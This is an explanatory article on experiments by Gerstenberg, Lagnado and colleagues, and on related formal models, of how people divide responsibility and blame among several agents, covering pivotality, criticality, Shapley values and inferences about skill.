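# Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado on how people assign responsibility and blame

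## Dividing responsibility among several agents: the problem and the first experiment

Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado are psychologists who study how people divide responsibility when several agents together produce one outcome. Gerstenberg runs a lab, CICL, at Stanford University. Lagnado is professor of cognitive and decision sciences at University College London, according to Behavioral Scientist's profile *David Lagnado*. The two began this work in London, and Stanford CICL's *Publications* page lists work from a 2009 master's thesis on multiple causes to 2026 papers on topics such as responsibility for influencing others. They usually turn a candidate principle into a formula, show people a small game or story, and compare people's ratings with the formula's predictions.

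The natural starting point is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. By this test, a player's mistake caused her team's loss if the team would not have lost without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and it usually gives a sensible answer when there is only one agent.

The but-for test often fails when there are several agents. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, start from a real police siege in London. A drunk and suicidal barrister aimed a gun at the police, and three marksmen shot him dead. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, the heart and the liver, any one of which would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined, because it would still have happened if any one of the marksmen had not fired. By the but-for test, none of the three caused it.

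One proposed fix is to describe the outcome more precisely, since the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did without the first marksman's shot. Lagnado and colleagues reasonably reject this because the inquest was meant to establish why he died, and the exact pattern of wounds was irrelevant to that.

### Causal models and degrees of responsibility

A better fix uses a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. The model of the siege has six yes-or-no variables: whether the barrister aims, whether the police command gives the order to prepare to shoot, whether each of the three marksmen fires, and whether the barrister dies. Each marksman fires if the order has gone out and the barrister aims. The barrister dies if at least one marksman fires. To evaluate a counterfactual, one sets a variable's value directly, keeps the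 rules for the other variables, and works out what follows. If the first marksman is set not to fire, the other two still fire, so the barrister still dies.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to loosen the but-for test. On their definition, one event causes another if the second depends on the first, either in the actual situation or in some permitted variation of it. If any two of the marksmen had not fired, the death would have depended on the third, so all three count as causes. The definition needs conditions on which variations are permitted, and philosophers still dispute those conditions, but simple overdetermination like this is one of the easier cases.

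This still yields only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a matter of degree. Call an agent pivotal if the outcome would have changed had that agent alone acted differently. Then an agent who is a cause of the outcome has

responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

where N is the fewest changes to the actual situation that would make the agent pivotal. Anyone who is not a cause gets 0. Psychologists who test this rule call it the structural model.

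For example, if an eleven-member committee votes 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already pivotal, because one switch would reverse the result. So N is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, one member's vote would be pivotal only if five of the other ten switched, splitting those ten 5–5. So N is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each would have responsibility 1/501. In the siege, each marksman has responsibility 1/3, because two other shots would have to be removed before his own became pivotal, while the barrister's act of aiming the gun has responsibility 1.

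Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. Responsibility depends on what actually happened, whereas blame also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. An agent's blame is their expected responsibility, which is the average of their responsibility across every situation they thought possible, weighted by the probability they gave each one. In the clearest example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. Yet each of the ten has blame 1/10 if they think every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one.

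Lagnado and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a doctor whose patient dies of a very rare allergic reaction to a drug. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor is not to blame because he had no reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern give a harder version in which the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and this is documented in the medical literature. Blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer would argue for using the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which make blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and it can't be used to decide which set is right.

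The quantity 1/(N + 1) also leaves out intention. Someone who foresees a death and wants it gets the same score as someone who foresees it with regret. Lagnado and colleagues therefore call it *causal* responsibility, the degree to which an action brought the outcome about, and treat blame in the ordinary sense as something more.

### How the task changes the answer

The rule's predictions depend on how individual efforts combine. In an additive task, everyone's contribution counts towards a total, as in a tug-of-war. In a conjunctive task, the team succeeds only if every member succeeds, as in a human pyramid, which collapses if one acrobat is out of position. In a disjunctive task, one member's success is enough, as when a quiz team wins the point if anyone knows the answer.

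In a disjunctive task, a team of four wins if at least one member passes. If only one passes, that member has responsibility 1 for the win. If two pass, each has 1/2, and if all four pass, each has 1/4. If all four fail, each has responsibility 1 for the loss, since any one of them could have prevented it. In a conjunctive task, the team wins only if everyone passes. If all four pass, each has responsibility 1 for the win. If all four fail, each has only 1/4 for the loss, because three teammates would have to pass before the fourth could make a difference. Until 2010, it was an open question whether ordinary people judge this way.

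### The Triangle Game

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first empirical test of the structural model. Sixty-nine participants, recruited by email with the chance of a prize from a £150 draw, each played ten rounds of a counting game in a team with three computer players. In each round, participants looked at a complicated diagram for 12 seconds, counted the triangles in it and typed in their answer. The screen then showed the correct answer and whether the team had won or lost, followed by a table of all four players' answers and errors. Participants used sliders to rate how responsible each player, including themselves, was for the result, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very).

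The experimenters assigned each participant at random to one of three conditions, which differed only in the rule for the team result:

- **Sum:** the team lost if the four errors added up to more than 6.
- **Least:** the least accurate player decided the result, and the team lost if that player's error was more than 2.
- **Most:** the most accurate player decided the result, and the team won only if that player had the exact answer.

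The sum rule is additive. The least rule is conjunctive for winning, since everyone has to be within 2, and disjunctive for losing, since one bad answer is enough. The most rule is disjunctive for winning and conjunctive for losing.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three ways of predicting the ratings. The matching model ignores the team rule and bases responsibility only on the player's error. For an error of 4, it predicts a rating of 4 after a loss and 6 (10 minus 4) after a win. The counterfactual model applies the but-for test, assigning 10 to a pivotal player and 0 to everyone else. The structural model multiplies 1/(N + 1) by 10 to fit the scale. None of the models has adjustable settings, so none could be tuned to a particular condition.

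The paper works through a round that the team lost under the least rule.

| Player | Error | Matching | Counterfactual | Structural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby both missed the limit of 2, so the loss is overdetermined. If John had met the limit, the team would still have lost because of Toby, and vice versa. Under the counterfactual model, nobody is therefore responsible. The matching model assigns some responsibility to Kathy and Mark, who did what the rule required. Only the structural model assigns responsibility to just John and Toby. Each gets 5 because one change, to the other's answer, would make him pivotal.

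The participants paid attention to the rules. Average ratings were about the same in all three conditions, but how a rating depended on a player's error differed between conditions, for both wins and losses. To compare the models, Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each model's predictions with each participant's 40 ratings. The median correlation was 0.42 for the matching model, 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.61 for the structural model. The structural model fitted 52 of the 69 participants best, and the matching model fitted the other 17 best.

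The structural model clearly performed better than these two alternatives, though they were not strong ones. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for a little over a third of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. Some of the remaining variation is presumably noise, but some was systematic.

The set-up also limits the conclusions the ratings can support. Participants knew nothing about what the other players intended or foresaw, and presumably assumed that everyone was trying to win, so "blame" in this paper means little more than responsibility for a loss. The teammates were computer players, but the study did not examine whether that mattered. Experiments on AI partners came much later. Participants also knew the team rule from the start. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suspected that people who had to work out the rule by playing would at first match their ratings to players' errors, and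 only later consider who could have changed the result.

### Error size, and what counts as one change

The structural model did not account for the size of the errors. Under the least rule, errors of 3 and 4 both break the limit, so the model treats them alike, but participants blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3. Under the most rule, the team loses only when nobody has the exact answer, so every player is pivotal and the model gives everyone a 10. Participants still gave higher ratings to players who were further from the answer.

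Part of the trouble is that the formula doesn't specify how to count N. Gerstenberg and Lagnado counted one change per player, however far that player's answer had to move. Counting points of error instead changes the result for the lost round in the table. Making John pivotal means moving Toby from 3 to 2, which is one point, so John still gets 5. Making Toby pivotal means moving John from 4 to 2, which is two points, so Toby gets 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. John now carries more of the blame than Toby, as participants' ratings would suggest.

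Chockler and Halpern had noticed the problem. They point out that a modeller could represent the 11–0 vote with one variable for one voter and a single combined variable for the other ten. One change to the combined variable then makes the lone voter pivotal, so that voter's responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2 although nobody has voted differently. Halpern's later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), describes a case in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the bloc, the second voter's responsibility is 1/2, because one change (to 500–500) makes the second voter pivotal. It falls to 0 if the bloc has to vote together, because the second voter can then never affect the result.

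Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables different weights, so that a change to a heavily weighted one counts for more. Lagnado and colleagues are inclined to see the dependence on the model as a strength, since real disputes about responsibility are often about which model of the situation is right. That seems fair for courtrooms, but in an experiment, a prediction that changes with the unit of counting is hard to refute unless the experimenter fixes the unit in advance. Later experiments mostly avoided this problem by using tasks that players either pass or fail.

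Changing the unit does not help with losses under the most rule, because every player is already pivotal and N is 0 however one counts. For these cases, Lagnado and colleagues propose also counting how many changes it would take to stop a pivotal player from being pivotal. A player who was off by 1 came within a point of winning the round, and a player who was off by 5 was five points away, so the second deserves more blame. The proposal fits the ratings, but they devised it after seeing those ratings, so the Triangle Game cannot count as a test of it.

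### Shares that need not add up

Under the structural model, people's responsibility for an outcome does not have to add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 vote, six people each have responsibility 1, for a total of 6, while in the 11–0 vote, eleven people each have responsibility 1/6, for a total of a little under 2. Lagnado and colleagues find support for this in moral philosophy, where Michael Zimmerman has argued that several people can each be fully responsible for something they did together, and in criminal law, where having accomplices does not reduce a murderer's sentence.

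A fixed total is useful for other purposes, such as dividing the cost of damage. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. If either rock alone would have broken it, each child has responsibility 1/2, and charging each of them $50 seems natural. If it took both rocks, each child has responsibility 1, and these values don't determine how to split the bill.

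The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the standard tool for dividing a fixed total. According to the survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists first used it to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. If agents join a group one at a time, each adds some amount when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds across every possible joining order.

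Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply this to blame. In their opening example, a hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die out. Each is hardly to blame as an individual, since he believed, correctly, that nothing he did alone would matter. But the group is clearly to blame if it could have coordinated.

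Their method therefore begins with the group. It measures how far the group could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and reduces that figure according to how burdensome the coordination would have been. If no two fishermen share a language, group blame is close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. They defend this choice with three requirements: the shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and an agent who contributes more to the blame of every possible subgroup must not receive less blame. An earlier theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young implies that only the Shapley value meets all three.

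Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) formally extends the idea to systems in which actions have uncertain results. It describes two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the total responsibility to be divided is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

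The first vehicle's share is the average of two differences. If the second vehicle brakes, the first one's decision not to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, a difference of 0.48. If the second does not brake, that decision raises the chance from 0.2 to 1, a difference of 0.8, so the average is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24, and the two shares add up to 0.88. The first vehicle has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work, so its decision not to use them made a bigger difference. If both vehicles had perfect brakes, each would get 1/2 by this method, while the structural model would give each 1.

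These are proposals about how one *should* divide responsibility, and neither paper tests them on people's judgments. In the Triangle Game every player had a separate slider, so participants could give all four players a ten or all four a zero. Lagnado and colleagues read the experiments up to 2013 as evidence that people do not divide up a fixed sum. The Triangle Game alone is weak evidence for that, because when a result was overdetermined, ratings fell as more players shared in the success or failure. The structural model predicts this drop, but one would also expect it if a fixed amount of responsibility were divided among more players.

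## Making a difference and being important beforehand

Psychologists call the division of a fixed amount of responsibility *diffusion of responsibility*, and it remains a simpler explanation of the Triangle Game ratings. It often agrees with the structural model when all players have the same role. If a team needs all three of its players to succeed and all three fail, both rules assign each player 1/3 of the blame. If only two fail, both rules assign each of those two 1/2.

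Relative performance is another possible explanation. When teammates fail at the same task, the task looks hard, and others may blame people less for failing at a hard task. Neither explanation relies on counterfactuals or the team rule.

### Substitutes and complements

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, separated these explanations by giving teammates different roles. In their first experiment, 83 education students in Jerusalem read about four chefs in a television contest. Chefs A and B each make a starter, C makes the main dish and D makes the dessert. The team wins if at least one starter, the main dish and the dessert all succeed. A and B are substitutes, since one good starter makes the other unnecessary. A and C are complements, since both must succeed for either to help.

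The team loses in every version of the story, and A always fails. Under diffusion, A's blame should rise by the same amount whether B or C succeeds, because three people share the blame instead of four. The structural model distinguishes the two cases by how many changes it would take to make A pivotal. When everyone fails, it takes two, because C and D would both have to succeed. If B succeeds, it takes three, because B would also have to fail. If C succeeds, it takes one, because only D would still have to succeed.

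The second experiment used the same team rule with 61 psychology students at University College London. Players of a game replaced the chefs. In the game, a dot jumped to a new place each time the player clicked it, and a player succeeded by clicking it often enough in the time allowed. Participants tried the game and then rated, from 0 to 10, how much each player in a losing team was to blame.

| Who succeeds | A's share under diffusion | A's responsibility under the structural model | A's average blame rating |
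| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B (substitute) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C (complement) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D (A is pivotal) | 1/2 | 1 | 6.95 |

A's blame fell sharply when B succeeded. Diffusion of responsibility predicts that it would rise, because fewer people were left to share the blame. Relative performance also predicts a rise, because B's success at the same task should make A's failure look worse. Ratings of the chefs on a seven-point scale followed the same pattern. A's blame was 5.55 when everyone failed, 4.46 when B succeeded and 5.43 when C succeeded.

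The evidence on complements is weaker. The structural model predicts that C's success alone will raise A's blame, but it did not reliably do so in either experiment. A's blame rose only when C and D both succeeded, which made A pivotal. Zultan and colleagues had no explanation for this result. It doesn't support diffusion either, because diffusion also predicts that C's success alone will raise A's blame.

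As in the Triangle Game, "blame" here means little more than responsibility for a loss, and Zultan and colleagues say they treat the two as the same.

### More than one way to become pivotal

When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B. The structural model assigns all four a responsibility of 1/3, since each is two changes away from being pivotal. But A can become pivotal in only one way, if C and D succeed, while C can become pivotal in two ways, if D and A succeed or if D and B succeed.

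Zultan and colleagues therefore revised the model to count every path by which an agent could become pivotal. A path is a set of changes to teammates' results, and it counts only if every change in it is necessary. If the paths require n₁, n₂, … changes, then

N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

and responsibility is still 1/(N + 1). If the agent is already pivotal, N is 0. Each extra path lowers N and so raises responsibility, and short paths matter more than long ones.

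In the four-player team, A has one path of two changes, so N is 2 and A's responsibility is 1/3, as before. B's is the same. C has two paths of two changes each, so N = 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 and C's responsibility is 1/2, as is D's. C would also be pivotal if A, B and D all succeeded, but this doesn't count as a third path because either A's success or B's would be superfluous.

They had designed this rule to fit the first two experiments, so they tested it on a new team in a third, with 40 American participants and a scale from 0 to 20. This team wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. If everyone fails, the original structural model gives C and D 1/2 each. The revised model gives D more than C, because C can become pivotal only if D succeeds, while D can become pivotal if C succeeds (one change) or if both A and B do (two changes). For D, N = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and responsibility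 is 0.6.

As predicted, the ratings were highest for D (19.25), followed by C (15.35) and A (13.00). A's blame fell to 8.13 when C, A's substitute in this team, succeeded. Success by B, A's complement, again made no reliable difference.

Zultan and colleagues were surprised that C's blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded. None of their models predicts this, because C is one change away from being pivotal whether or not B succeeds. They point out that B and C are substitutes of a sort, since B's success brings the team closer to managing without C. The drop fits the general idea that a substitute's success reduces blame, but their formula doesn't imply it.

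### Importance before anyone acts

Both versions of the structural model give full responsibility to anyone who is pivotal. Lagnado and colleagues argue that this is wrong for bystanders. Suppose any one onlooker could stop an attack, but nobody steps in. Each onlooker is pivotal, because the victim would have been safe if that person alone had acted. The model therefore gives each of them a responsibility of 1, whether there is one onlooker or fifty. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also help.

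They solve this by adding criticality, which is how important an agent's contribution appears before anyone has acted. An onlooker is highly critical when alone but not when among fifty. The number of people matters less if the task requires all of them. If fending off three attackers would take three onlookers and exactly three are present, each is highly critical.

Lagnado and colleagues use a simple rule to put numbers on this. Anyone whose success the team cannot do without has a criticality of 1, and substitutes divide it equally. In the chefs' team, C and D have 1, and A and B have 1/2 each. Responsibility is then a weighted sum:

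responsibility = α + W × criticality + (1 − W) × pivotality

Pivotality is 1/(N + 1), as in the original structural model. The constant α shifts all the predictions up or down, and W, between 0 and 1, sets how much criticality counts. Both come from fitting the model to people's ratings.

This also explains why participants blamed C and D more than A and B when all four failed. All four were equally pivotal, but C and D were more critical. It does not explain the surprising fall in C's blame in the third experiment, because B's success changes neither C's criticality nor C's pivotality.

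To test the model, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online. Participants first rated how critical player A was in eight dot-clicking teams. They then saw results for various teams, four at a time, and rated how responsible A was for each result on a slider from 0 to 100.

Some comparisons varied one factor and held the other fixed. In two losing teams, A was one change away from being pivotal, so pivotality was 1/2 in both. Participants gave A an average rating of 25 when A was one of three substitutes and 66 when A's success was essential. Another comparison varied A's distance from being pivotal and kept A's success essential throughout. A's average rating was 48 at two changes away, 58 at one change away, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was pivotal.

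One comparison involved two teams of four in which everyone failed. In the first, a single success would have been enough, so A was pivotal but had a criticality of only 1/4. In the second, all four had to succeed, so A had a criticality of 1 but was three changes away from being pivotal. Participants held A more responsible in the second team, even though A's success alone would not have changed the outcome. The weighted sum can reproduce this only if W is above 1/2. For example, if W is 0.6 and α is ignored, A's responsibility is 0.55 in the first team and 0.70 in the second.

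Across all the cases, the combined model's predictions correlated 0.90 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.77 for structural pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. This is good evidence for including both. The evidence for measuring pivotality by degrees is weaker, since a combination of criticality and the plain but-for test reached 0.89, and the two measures of pivotality made very similar predictions for most of the cases in this experiment. The main support for the graded measure is that participants gave substantial responsibility to players who were not pivotal, and somewhat more to those who were closer to being pivotal.

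The design may also have exaggerated the role of criticality. Participants had just rated it in the first part of the experiment, and then often saw different team structures side by side.

The experiment also lends some support to an idea that Lagnado and colleagues had drawn from the Triangle Game, that a pivotal player's responsibility depends on how many changes would stop the player from being pivotal. They compared two losses in which A was pivotal and equally critical. A's average rating was 84 when one change would have stopped A from being pivotal, and 95 when it would have taken three. Wins showed a similar difference (72 against 84). The weighted sum does not account for the number of changes.

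### What makes someone seem critical?

*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) tested the rough rule for criticality against four alternatives. One was the probability that a player will turn out to be pivotal, whether the team wins or loses. This resembles a standard definition in research on public goods games, where people decide whether to contribute money to something that benefits everyone. It fails on a simple case with two players, A and B, who each have a 50% chance of success. If the team needs only one success, A is pivotal when B fails, and if it needs both, A is pivotal when B succeeds. The probability is 1/2 either way, but people see A as more critical when the team needs both.

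The most successful alternative, which they call the credit model, is based only on wins. A player's criticality is the probability that the player is pivotal, given that the team wins. If two players each have a 50% chance of success and the task is disjunctive, the team can win in three equally likely ways: A succeeds alone, B succeeds alone, or both succeed. A is pivotal only in the first, so A's criticality is 1/3. In a conjunctive task, the team wins only if both succeed, so A is pivotal in every win and A's criticality is 1.

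The credit model and the 2013 rule make very similar predictions for the teams in the 2013 experiment. To distinguish between them, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 40 people about a team that wins if A succeeds or if B and C both do. The 2013 rule divides criticality equally between A and the pair, and gives each member of the pair the pair's full share, so all three players get 1/2. The credit model predicts that A should seem more critical than B, because A is pivotal in three of the five ways to win and B in only one. Participants rated A's criticality at 17.2 out of 20 and B's at 12.0, as the credit model predicts.

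That result still left a close competitor, the necessity model, which compares the team's chance of winning if the player fails with its chance if the player succeeds:

criticality = 1 − P(win if the player fails)/P(win if the player succeeds)

Unlike the credit model, this formula does not include the player's own chance of success. In a second experiment, 70 students saw how often each player had succeeded in practice before they rated criticality. One team needed A and at least one of B and C to succeed. A had succeeded in 70% of practice rounds and B in 30%. The necessity model gives C a criticality of 0.70 regardless of C's skill, while the credit model gives a value that rises from 0.19 to 0.68 as C's success rate goes from 10% to 90%. Participants rated C as more critical when C was more skilled, as the credit model predicts.

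The credit model had the highest correlation with the average ratings (0.85, against 0.77 for the necessity model). It was the best fit for 50 of the 70 participants, and the necessity model was the best fit for three. But one of the credit model's predictions was clearly wrong. In a disjunctive task with three equally skilled players, it predicts a criticality of 0.22 for each player if they succeed 30% of the time and 0.06 if they succeed 70% of the time. Participants rated the players about the same in both cases.

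The reason people focus on wins is not obvious. The experimenters asked how critical a player was for the team's "result", a neutral word, but Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may hear a question about success when a team is trying to win. They suspect that the focus would weaken if neither outcome were clearly the good one.

These experiments compared models of criticality, not of blame. They show that the 2013 rule is wrong as a general account of how critical people think someone is. Using the credit model in the weighted sum would barely change the fit to the 2013 ratings, because the two measures are almost perfectly correlated for those teams. It is an open question whether this change would improve predictions of blame in other cases.

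### One calculation instead of two

Pivotality and criticality may not be separate factors. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a single calculation to explain why people consider some causes more important than others. When a forest burns, for example, people pick out the lightning rather than the oxygen as the cause.

On their account, people imagine many alternative versions of what happened. In each version, every player's result either stays the same, with some probability, or is redrawn according to how likely that player was to succeed beforehand. A player's causal importance is the correlation between that player's success and the team's across these versions.

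This calculation has no separate terms for pivotality or criticality, but it tends to reproduce the effects of both. The imagined versions stay close to what happened, so a player who was pivotal strongly influences the team's result in many of them. An essential player also tends to have a higher correlation than one with substitutes, because the team never wins without the essential player.

Quillien and Lucas reanalysed the three 2012 experiments and the 2013 one. They repeatedly fitted each model to all but one of the conditions and used it to predict the condition left out. Their model had the smaller average error in every experiment. The difference was clear in the 2012 dot-clicking experiment (0.17 against 0.25) and slight in the others (0.23 against 0.25, 0.33 against 0.35, and 0.48 against 0.51).

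Quillien and Lucas's model also predicts the result that surprised Zultan and colleagues. They assume that each player had a 50% chance of success, and their own experiments suggest that a result stays as it was with probability 0.73. With these settings, the correlation between C's success and the team's is about 0.32 when everyone fails and about 0.23 when B succeeds, so C's blame should fall, as it did. However, the model does no better than its rivals on complements. In the 2012 dot-clicking team, A's correlation rises from about 0.08 to 0.20 when C succeeds, but participants' blame for A hardly changed.

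According to the *Supplementary Information* to Quillien and Lucas's paper, people's ratings in the 2013 data also vary with criticality more than the model's predictions do. Quillien and Lucas concede that the existing studies they reanalysed, which include these four, do not rule out other counterfactual models. The main attraction of their account is its breadth. It covers judgments about games of chance and about which states won Joe Biden the 2020 election, whereas the criticality–pivotality model was built only for responsibility and blame.

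### Machines and children

The criticality–pivotality model makes no reference to minds, so it should apply equally well to the parts of a machine. Gordo, Gómez-Sánchez and Moreno-Ríos tested this in *Responsibility attribution about mechanical devices by children and adults* (2023) and replicated the earlier findings with adults. This suggests that criticality and pivotality apply to causal responsibility in general, whether or not we see the agents as people with duties.

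They then gave the task to children aged 8 to 13, along with a short test of counterfactual reasoning. The children considered both criticality and pivotality, but the older ones were more sensitive to pivotality. Children's pivotality judgments also correlated with their counterfactual test scores. One would expect this if judging pivotality means imagining how things could have gone otherwise, although two abilities that both improve with age could be correlated without one depending on the other.

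## What was expected of the agent, and who could have taken their place

A model that fits machine parts as well as it fits people must leave out a lot about people. If two players in a dot-clicking team have the same role and the same result, the models of blame assign them equal blame, even if one is an expert who had a bad day and the other has never succeeded. The models also leave out whether the players wanted to win. A player's known success rate can affect criticality, but only through the odds before the game. None of the models accounts for what a result reveals about the player.

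Psychologists use the term "dispositional inference" for a conclusion that an observer draws about an agent's character or ability from an action. Such inferences help explain why people sometimes hold an agent more responsible for a surprising action and sometimes less.

### Luck and skill

Most theories predict that people hold agents more responsible for unexpected actions than for expected ones. In 2015, however, the psychologists Johnson and Rips found the reverse for good outcomes, with agents getting more credit if they had picked the option most likely to work. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, including Lagnado, argue in *Lucky or clever?* (2018) that the effect of surprise depends on what it suggests about the agent.

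Suppose a goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time, but dives left, and the ball goes left. A game-show contestant faces a spinner that is 80% yellow and 20% blue, bets on blue, and wins. The odds and the results are the same, but the goalkeeper seems to have anticipated the shot, while the contestant seems to have made a poor bet and been lucky.

The model has three types of agent. An average agent goes by the odds, a skilled agent tends to sense what will happen this time, and an unskilled agent tends to get it backwards. All three sometimes choose otherwise, so a single choice never settles which type someone is. The observer weighs the types by Bayes' theorem:

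P(type | choice, situation) ∝ P(choice | type, situation) × P(type)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A type becomes more likely if it was plausible to begin with and would probably have made that choice. The observer then works out how often such a person will succeed in future. The agent gets more credit for a good outcome if this rate is higher than the observer expected beforehand, and more blame for a bad outcome if it is lower.

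The other step is to judge whether the action made a difference, which the model measures by pivotality. The two parts simply add up:

responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected success) + w₂ × pivotality

As before, the constants come from fitting the model to the ratings.

In the first experiment, 83 online participants rated either goalkeepers or contestants from 0 to 100. The chosen option had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, and the outcome was good or bad. Both goalkeepers and contestants got more blame for a failure when their choice had been less likely to work. Goalkeepers got more credit for surprising saves than for expected ones, but contestants got less credit for surprising wins.

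The second experiment told 82 new participants about the three types of agent. They rated credit and blame as before, then estimated how likely each player was to be of each type. These are the averages for a player who succeeded with the 20% option:

| | Goalkeeper | Contestant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the player is skilled | 68% | 57% |
| Chance that the player is average | 20% | 20% |
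| Chance that the player is unskilled | 12% | 23% |
| Expected success before the action | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Expected success after the action | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average credit | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Average credit for success with the 80% option | 61.0 | 63.5 |

Expected success is 0 for an unskilled player, 0.63 for an average one and 1 for a skilled one. After the surprising save, the goalkeeper's figure is 0.195 × 0.63 + 0.682 × 1, or about 0.80. The figures for before the action come from fitting the model, because the experimenters never asked for them. The model uses the changes in expected success to predict credit of 75.5 for the goalkeeper, which is close, and 61.6 for the contestant, which is somewhat too high.

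The contrast between the settings was weaker than in the first experiment, presumably because participants had just read that some contestants could foresee the spinner. Fourteen of the 41 people in the spinner condition did not believe this. They thought a surprising winner was as likely to be unskilled as skilled, and they gave more credit for expected wins. The other 27 inferred skill and gave more credit for surprising wins. Among those rating goalkeepers, 9 responded the first way and 32 the second.

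This split is better evidence for the model than the comparison between settings, because the overall difference in inferred types between goalkeepers and contestants was not statistically reliable. But participants rated credit before they judged types, so some may have picked a type to fit their rating.

The goalkeepers' and contestants' choices were always pivotal, since the other choice would have reversed the result. The third experiment varied whether the choice was pivotal. Its 41 participants considered gardeners who chose between a fertiliser with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 70% chance. Participants also learned whether the unchosen fertiliser would have worked.

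| Choice and outcome | Rating if pivotal | Rating if not pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% fertiliser, flower fails (blame) | 73.7 | 35.6 |
| 70% fertiliser, flower fails (blame) | 32.9 | 20.3 |
| 30% fertiliser, flower grows (credit) | 77.3 | 41.9 |
| 70% fertiliser, flower grows (credit) | 52.3 | 39.6 |

Both steps affected blame, but their effects did not quite add up as the formula requires. Being pivotal raised blame by 38 points when the gardener had chosen the worse bet and by 13 when the gardener had chosen the better one, whereas the model predicts increases of 28 and 22.

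Participants also inferred more from failure than the model predicts. If neither fertiliser would have worked, the flower's failure is no evidence about the gardener's skill. Yet when a gardener had used the 30% fertiliser in such a case, participants judged it 54% likely that the gardener was bad, while the model predicts 33%. They may have assumed that good gardeners can make flowers grow with anything.

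Across the second and third experiments, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.86 in cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.70 using only the change in expected success and 0.63 using only pivotality. It was 0.66 for a rival model based on whether the agent had picked the better bet.

### Committee votes

Each agent in those experiments acted alone. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, returned to groups and measured each of the two steps with a separate question.

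Their participants read about political committees voting on a policy. In one example, the Democrats support a policy that needs all five votes to pass. Two of the three Democrats and one of the two Republicans vote for it, so it fails. Allie, the third Democrat, votes against it. Her party and her colleagues' votes both suggested she would vote for it, so the model treats her surprising vote as a sign of a strong personal preference.

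The importance of her vote depends on its pivotality and on how many people voted the way the result went. Its pivotality is 1/2, because one other vote would have to change before hers could decide the result. Two people voted against.

In the first experiment, 40 people rated how surprising and how important one member's vote was in each of 27 five-member committees. The cases differed in which party supported the policy, which party each member belonged to, how each member voted and how many votes the policy needed. The model's predictions correlated 0.98 with the average surprise ratings and 0.92 with the average importance ratings.

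Another 208 people rated responsibility across 170 votes, 24 of which came from the first experiment. For those 24, the earlier group's surprise and importance ratings predicted the new group's responsibility ratings well (a correlation of 0.86). Each extra point of importance was associated with 0.43 more points of responsibility, compared with only 0.14 for surprise.

Across all 170 votes, the full model had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.76 without surprise and 0.29 with surprise alone. Including surprise made a small but reliable improvement to the predictions, but in these committees the causal step accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy. The model also didn't account for people assigning more responsibility to members who helped to pass a policy than to members who helped to block one.

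Langenhoff and colleagues suspected that character would matter more when the stakes were moral. In a third experiment, with 236 people, committees voted either to change the font of government documents or to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Pivotality strongly affected judgments of responsibility for the font change, but its effect for corporal punishment was about a quarter as large and could have been zero. Pivotality did not affect how morally wrong participants rated the vote for corporal punishment.

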